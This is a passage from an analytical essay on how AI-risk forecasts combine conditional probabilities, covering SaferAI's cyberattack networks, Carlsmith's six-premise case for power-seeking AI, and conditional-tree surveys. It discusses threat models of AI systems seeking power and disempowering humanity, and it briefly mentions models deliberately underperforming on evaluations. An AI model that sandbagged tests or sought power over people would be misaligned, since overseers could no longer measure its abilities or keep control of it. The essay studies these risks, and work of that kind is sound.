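Their claim is correct if "step 2 succeeded" means that the attack has got past step 2, because every earlier step must then have succeeded too. It can be wrong if the phrase refers to step 2 alone. Suppose steps 1 and 2 are independent and each succeeds with probability 0.5. Step 3 succeeds with probability 0.9 if both of them did, and with probability 0.1 if only step 2 did. The true probability that all three succeed is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225. But an expert who knew only that step 2 had succeeded would give step 3 a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the product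 would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If the 0.9 and 0.1 were swapped, the product would still be 0.125, but the true probability would be 0.025.

It is unclear which meaning the estimators had in mind. Murray and colleagues define every step as a separate yes-or-no factor and say the order of the terms need not match the order of the attack. Both points suggest the narrower meaning. In the methodology paper, however, they describe the estimates as conditional on the success of "previous steps", in the plural. The summary of the experts' discussion also includes an argument that someone who had completed all the previous tasks would know the victim's systems well. At least some of the human experts therefore seem to have used the meaning that makes the calculation correct.

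It is less clear whether the language model, which supplied the estimates for eight scenarios, assumed that earlier steps had succeeded. The methodology paper gives a prompt for estimating the average success rate at a step across varied attempts. The prompt's fixed wording does not include this condition, but it has a space for assumptions about the step, where the condition may have been added.

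The distinction matters most when attackers differ in skill. Some experts argued in discussion that AI would mainly help the weaker criminal groups. Suppose half the groups succeed at each of six steps with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, and that AI raises the weaker groups' probability to 0.6 but doesn't help the stronger ones. The table shows how the estimated probability of a successful attack depends on what the experts assume when they judge each step.

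| What experts assume about the other steps | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier steps succeeded | 0.27 | 0.29 | 1.09 times |
| The step just before succeeded | 0.14 | 0.22 | 1.5 times |
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.18 | 3.8 times |

The first row is correct. Strong groups carry out nearly all the successful attacks in this example, so helping the weak ones adds only 9%. If experts instead gave an average success rate for each step, the estimated probability would almost quadruple. The example is extreme, but it shows that a mistake about conditioning does not cancel out when comparing the risk with and without AI. Even the comparisons that Murray and colleagues consider more reliable than the exact numbers could therefore be misleading.

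They could settle this by including the full condition in every question: "Given that the attack has succeeded at every step so far, how likely is it to succeed at this one?" This would not require additional estimates.

### What the missing probabilities would be needed for

Murray and colleagues concede that their network is "somewhat underparameterized". It is designed to give only the probability that all the steps succeed. Nobody has estimated the table rows in which an earlier step failed, so the network cannot give, for example, the probability that one step succeeds given that another did.

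That is enough to estimate the damage, but not always enough to choose a defence, which is one of the network's proposed uses. In the example without AI, suppose a company installs a defence that stops every weak group at the first step and has no effect on the strong ones. The probability of passing the first step falls from 0.6 to 0.45. If an analyst changes only this number in the network, the probability of a successful attack falls by a quarter. The actual fall is about 0.1%, because the weak groups almost never completed an attack anyway. The analyst should also have raised the probabilities for the later steps, since only strong groups now reach them.

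Adding attacker skill as a parent of every step would solve this problem, but with two levels of skill the experts would have to make twice as many estimates for each step. A copula, which is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint distribution with a chosen strength of dependence, would need fewer estimates. Murray and colleagues discuss copulas but decide against using them in the cyber models, for simplicity. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom also worked on the cyber models, criticise published work on AI risk for neglecting dependence between events. They also warn that the graph of a Bayesian network is itself a strong assumption that is difficult to validate fully.

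The four main quantities can also depend on one another. Murray and colleagues note that more people might attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed, and that their model does not measure this effect. Suppose an expert considers two cases equally likely. In one, AI is very useful, and there are 300 attackers with a success rate of 0.4. In the other, AI is not very useful, and there are 100 attackers with a success rate of 0.1. If each attacker makes one attempt, the expected number of successes is (120 + 10)/2 = 65, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives only 200 × 0.25 = 50. This product could instead be too high if AI attracted newcomers less skilled than the existing attackers. A cross-impact matrix would have a cell for this pair of quantities, whereas the network connects them only through the benchmark scores.

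### Several scenarios at once

Each of the nine scenarios has its own network, although the same events can affect several scenarios. In one scenario, criminals steal login details and sell them to others, who use them for extortion. Murray and colleagues estimated the later damage with a rough calculation and suggested linking the networks in future.

Expected damages can be added without knowing how the scenarios depend on one another, as long as no damage is counted twice. But that dependence does affect the probability that several scenarios cause extreme damage in the same year. A common cause could make this probability far higher than it would be if the scenarios were independent, just as a hidden flaw could defeat the safeguards together.

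Murray and colleagues discuss one common cause that would affect their risk estimates rather than the attacks. If testers fail to bring out an AI system's full abilities, or the system deliberately performs below them, the benchmark score will be too low, and so will the estimated risk in every scenario. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of this happening would matter more than any other number in a model that included it.

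The simulation measures how unsure the experts are about average yearly damage, not how much damage varies from year to year. The methodology paper's abstract, however, describes results of the form "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages". If a type of attack causes $1 billion of damage once in a thousand years and none otherwise, the average is $1 million a year. Experts certain of that average would give no probability to an average of $1 billion or more, although there is a one in a thousand chance of losing that much in any given year. Murray and colleagues recognise that their method probably underestimates risk when rare events cause much of the harm, and they recommend modelling such events separately.

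### Where a fixed sequence of steps is a poor fit

Each network covers a single year and has no feedback. In particular, Murray and colleagues do not model how defenders would respond to AI-assisted attacks, because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. They say the models could include defences later.

So far SaferAI has tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. Its researchers believe it would also suit biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, since these too involve an actor and a sequence of steps that leads to measurable harm. They do not claim that it applies to more diffuse risks that depend on cascading effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

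The earlier example of competition, departures and incidents resembles these diffuse risks more than a cyberattack. An incident can happen without safety staff leaving or intense competition, so an analyst also needs the probability of an incident when those factors are absent, and cannot reduce each table to a single line.

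## Chains, trees and argument maps in forecasts of AI catastrophe

SaferAI's experts judged steps that have occurred in many real cyberattacks. There is no record of AI systems disempowering humanity, so forecasters who want to estimate its probability have to choose the intermediate steps themselves. They have usually linked these steps in simpler structures than a full Bayesian network.

### Carlsmith's six premises

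*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides one route to catastrophe into six premises about the period up to 2070. The premises concern AI systems that make plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. Carlsmith calls these APS systems. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

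| Premise | Probability, given all the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.14 |
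| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers cannot tell which probabilities he raised. Small changes would have been enough, since raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15% of its value doubles the product. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

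The six probabilities can take any values from 0 to 1 without contradiction, because each applies only to the cases in which all the earlier premises are true.

Two chains about the same events can give inconsistent probabilities. In an appendix, Carlsmith shortens the argument to three premises: APS systems become possible (0.65), safe ones are much harder to build (0.35), and unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (0.20). Whenever all six original premises hold, these three hold too, so the shorter argument must be at least as probable as the longer one. Yet the three premises multiply to 4.6%, and the original six to 5.1%. The gap is trivial, and Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers very lightly, but the inconsistency shows up only when the two chains are compared.

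The chain also omits what happens when a premise is false. Some of those cases don't matter, since a system that can't be built can't be deployed, but others do. For example, a government hoping to weaken the incentives to build APS systems would want to know how likely the third premise is without strong incentives. The six-premise version doesn't give this probability, but the appendix implies it. If the third premise has a probability of 0.35 overall and 0.40 with strong incentives, its probability without them must be (0.35 − 0.8 × 0.4)/0.2 = 0.15.

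### Marginal answers to conditional questions

Carlsmith acknowledges that people may find it hard to imagine learning that all the earlier premises are true. They may then give later premises probabilities close to their marginal ones and so underestimate the overall probability. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who calls this problem the "Multiple Stage Fallacy".

Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and each has a probability of 0.5 overall. All four depend on a shared condition, such as intense competition between developers, which is equally likely to hold or not. If it holds, each step has a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. If it doesn't, each has a probability of 0.2. Multiplying the marginal probabilities gives 0.5⁴ = 0.06. The true probability is

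0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ = 0.21.

A chain gives the right answer if the estimator revises each number in the light of the earlier steps.

| Step | Probability that the shared condition holds, given the earlier steps | Probability of the step, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.765 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.791 |

The product of the last column is 0.21. The shared condition appears nowhere in that chain, but the estimator has to account for it at every step. An estimator who moved only halfway from the marginal probabilities to the correct ones would get 0.12.

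Competition affects several of Carlsmith's premises in this way. He mentions it as a reason developers might knowingly deploy a risky system, and he expects that once less responsible developers use such systems, others will feel pressure to follow. A Bayesian network could make competition a parent of these premises, as SaferAI's cyber models make a benchmark score the parent of many quantities. Experts would then judge each premise with and without intense competition, which is easier than working out how much three earlier premises should change its probability.

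Carlsmith seems to have conditioned on the earlier premises. He writes that the probability of the fourth premise "goes up a lot" once he assumes the second and third. The figure of 0.65 doesn't show whether it went up enough.

Dependence can also make a later premise less likely. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to serve as warnings, and he thinks serious incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws or even international bans. A trillion dollars of damage might therefore make governments more likely to stop the systems before they disempower everyone. It would also show that earlier safeguards had failed. His 0.40 for the fifth premise has to reflect both effects, and an estimator who overlooked the government response would set it too high. A critic who thinks Carlsmith has neglected dependence therefore still has to show whether this made his estimate too high or too low.

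### How many premises, and which routes

The number of premises can itself affect the result. If a forecaster is unwilling to give any premise more than 0.9, the product cannot exceed 0.73 with three premises, 0.53 with six or 0.35 with ten. Carlsmith wrote the shorter version partly to check for this effect. He also reversed the premises, so that the reader estimates how likely humanity is to avoid catastrophe at each stage. All the versions imply a risk of about 5%, but their agreement is a weak test because he tried to make them consistent and had grown used to the original six premises.

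He disagrees that forecasters should stop dividing claims into steps. In a reply on the forum page *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he argues that a single overall estimate can hide how many things have to go wrong together. In the four-step example, someone who estimated the probability of catastrophe directly might picture one vivid story and say 0.5, which is as wrong as multiplying the marginals.

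A forecaster can give both kinds of estimate and compare them. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that employed Carlsmith, recommended a $231,000 contract for such an exercise with superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith reports that they gave probabilities for his premises and a direct probability of existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence. The premises and the direct question concern different events, so the two estimates need not match exactly, but a large gap would be a reason to recheck both.

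The opposite objection to a chain is that it leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith agrees, and calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives to do so, or a system that didn't meet his definition of APS might still seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He does not count catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people too much power, or those that AI systems cause without seeking power.

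Shared conditions have the opposite effect here. Suppose the catastrophe in the four-step example could also happen by a second route, with four steps of its own that depend on the same condition in the same way. The probability that at least one route leads to catastrophe is then 0.33. Treating the two routes as independent, each with a probability of 0.21, would give 0.37. A forecaster who ignores the shared condition underestimates the probability of each route, and one who allows for it within each route but not between them overestimates how much the second route adds to the total.

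### Asking experts what would change their minds

Carlsmith chose his premises himself, while the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find steps that would be informative to other people. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) explains that a conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network that links possible events to one final outcome. In this study the outcome was extinction, defined as AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

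The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. After about ten minutes of instruction, each person gave a probability of extinction and then described events that would change it. By default, these events formed a path of increasingly strong warning signs at three dates. Each event had to have a probability of at least 10%, in some cases given the event before it. They turned the answers into 75 questions with criteria precise enough that people could later agree on whether each event had happened.

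To rank the questions, they measured how much each answer would be expected to change a forecaster's belief. If U is extinction and c is the event in question, the value of information is

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U)),

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures the size of a change in probability from p to q. Dividing the VOI by the entropy of U gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average.

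One superforecaster put the probability of extinction at 0.1%. The same person gave a 0.5% probability that by 2030 AI systems would be keeping large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money, and said this would raise the risk of extinction to 10%. Learning whether this event had happened would therefore remove, on average, 25% of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction. If the event's probability had been 0.05%, learning whether it had happened would have removed only about 2%, even though the event would still have raised the risk a hundredfold.

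The survey program also checked for one kind of incoherence, asking forecasters to revise their answers if P(c) × P(U|c) was more than P(U), the same contradiction as in the licensing law example. In the superforecaster's answers, that product is 0.05%, half the total risk.

### What the rankings show

Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The researchers chose a smaller set based on these judgments and on rankings by colleagues who tried to answer as worried experts would. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts answered a few questions each.

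For the superforecasters, the most informative event was that AI unintentionally kills more than a million people by 2050 and the world does little to prevent a repetition. Learning whether this happens would remove, on average, 6.3% of their uncertainty about extinction. For the experts, the most informative event was that by 2070 no highly capable AI system has been found in tests and judged by specialists to be aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend. Learning whether this happens would remove an average of 14.7% of their uncertainty.

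McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the questions from their interviews with 10 popular ones from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher with the superforecasters than any of the popular ones. Among questions about events up to 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

Part of this advantage probably came from the filtering. The researchers chose most of the 13 questions because they scored well in the first round, which included the same eight superforecasters, but chose the website questions mainly for their popularity. The two of the 13 picked at random from the lower half of the first-round ranking placed 13th and 20th among the 23 questions. Good interviews may well produce better questions, but this comparison cannot separate their effect from that of the filtering.

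The rankings within the set are also fragile. On average, the superforecasters estimated that AI restrictions on voting, travel and money would multiply extinction risk by 13.4. One person's estimate of a hundredfold increase accounts for nearly all of that, because the other seven averaged no increase. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the questions' average scores, and they warn against putting much weight on individual ratings.

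A high score does not mean that an event causes extinction, because the researchers did not ask whether the links were causal. Assuming the absence of aligned AI by 2070 multiplied the experts' estimates of the risk by 1.5 on average but the superforecasters' by 0.8. The superforecasters' lower estimates do not imply that a government could reduce the risk by preventing alignment research from succeeding. The researchers suggest that some superforecasters took the absence of aligned AI as a sign that very capable AI had not arrived at all.

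### Sixteen scenarios

Most of the survey answers link one event at a time to extinction, like a single column of a cross-impact matrix. They don't show how the risk changes when several events happen. McCaslin and colleagues therefore took four of the superforecasters' most informative events: the AI restrictions, the million deaths, the feasibility of pathogens that could cause extinction, and the shutdown of an expensive AI system that had sought power. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each of the 16 combinations of these events happening or not, and the probability of extinction given each combination.

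The 16 combinations require 15 probabilities, and the probability of extinction given each combination adds another 16. These 31 numbers determine the joint distribution of all five factors without assuming independence or using a formula to fill gaps.

The averaged answers imply that the risk of extinction would be 10.7 times its overall level if all four events happened, and 0.3 times if none did. Answers about each event on its own could not have produced these figures. In the main survey, the four events multiplied the risk by average factors of 13.4, 23.2, 1.9 and 2.4. Multiplying these together gives about 1,400, which would turn the superforecasters' average risk of 0.25% into 350%. A few extreme answers inflate the larger factors, but multiplying the factors would be wrong even without these answers. If all four events are signs of the same underlying danger, each raises the estimated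 risk less once a forecaster knows about the others.

The researchers may have introduced an error when they combined the seven forecasters' answers. They averaged the probabilities of each scenario, separately averaged the probabilities of extinction within it, and multiplied the results. The combined tree gives an overall risk of 0.94%, up from 0.25% in the main survey some months earlier. McCaslin and colleagues attribute the rise to two people who changed their minds, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. But the main survey's eight forecasts add up to 2%, and the two changes add 3.5 percentage points, so the seven later forecasts should average at most about 0.8%. Separate averaging could explain the remaining difference, because it combines one person's high probability for a scenario with another person's high risk in it.

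The experts did not take part in this exercise. Their diagram shows separate links to extinction, and McCaslin and colleagues say that only the superforecasters' version is a true conditional tree. The public version on the forecasting website Metaculus, *Conditional Trees* (2024), also pairs each event only with extinction. Visitors can forecast extinction, four of the events, and extinction given each event separately.

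### Maps of the argument

Forecasters who answer the same conditional questions may still be using different models. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that they compare the models too. A forecaster could use a colleague's way of dividing up the problem, enter his or her own probabilities and calculate a new estimate. If the new estimate is still far from the colleague's, the two disagree about the probabilities. If it is close to the colleague's but far from the forecaster's earlier estimate, their original disagreement came from how they divided up the problem.

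In 2022, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project published a map linking hypotheses about how highly capable AI might arise, how quickly it might improve, whether training might give it goals of its own, how far safety research could help, and how people might lose control. The map builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements about AI safety. The researchers built it in software that can hold probabilities, but their report mainly describes which hypotheses bear on which others.

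Missing routes and shared causes are easier to notice in a map like this than in a chain. But the arrows between hypotheses do not show how strong each influence is or how several influences combine. Until the map includes probabilities, people who accept it can still reach very different estimates of the risk.

### Risk assessment in orders of magnitude

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. In their framework, assessors examine a particular AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge and what it can do in its surroundings. From these they trace pathways to harm in society, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

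The assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there are too few past cases to support precise probabilities. The uncertainty grows with each step in a pathway. If each of four steps has a probability between 0.1 and 1, the probability of the whole pathway could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 1.

Assessors still need to consider dependence when they use broad probability bands. In the four-step example, every probability they might give for a step (0.2, 0.5 or 0.8) falls in the band from 0.1 to 1. The correct result, 0.21, is also in that band, but ignoring the shared condition gives 0.06, which is in the band below.

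Wisakanto and colleagues recognise that risks often arise from unexpected interactions between capabilities, and they criticise developers' safety policies for overlooking these interactions. In the earlier example of two capabilities that are harmful only together, an assessor who traced a pathway from each one separately would find almost no danger. Assessors can't check every combination, so they have to choose which ones to examine, and they should record those choices along with their estimates.

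They also criticise safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, because one false claim can undermine the whole argument. Suppose a safety case depends on ten claims, each with a probability of 0.95. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.60. If they all depend on one assumption and are otherwise certain, it is 0.95. Without information about how the claims depend on one another, the probability could be as low as 0.5.

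Adding up separate risks is less sensitive to dependence. For ten kinds of catastrophe with a probability of 1% each, the probability of at least one is 9.6% if they are independent and can never be more than 10%. It could be as low as 1% if they would all happen together, so simple addition never underestimates the total risk.
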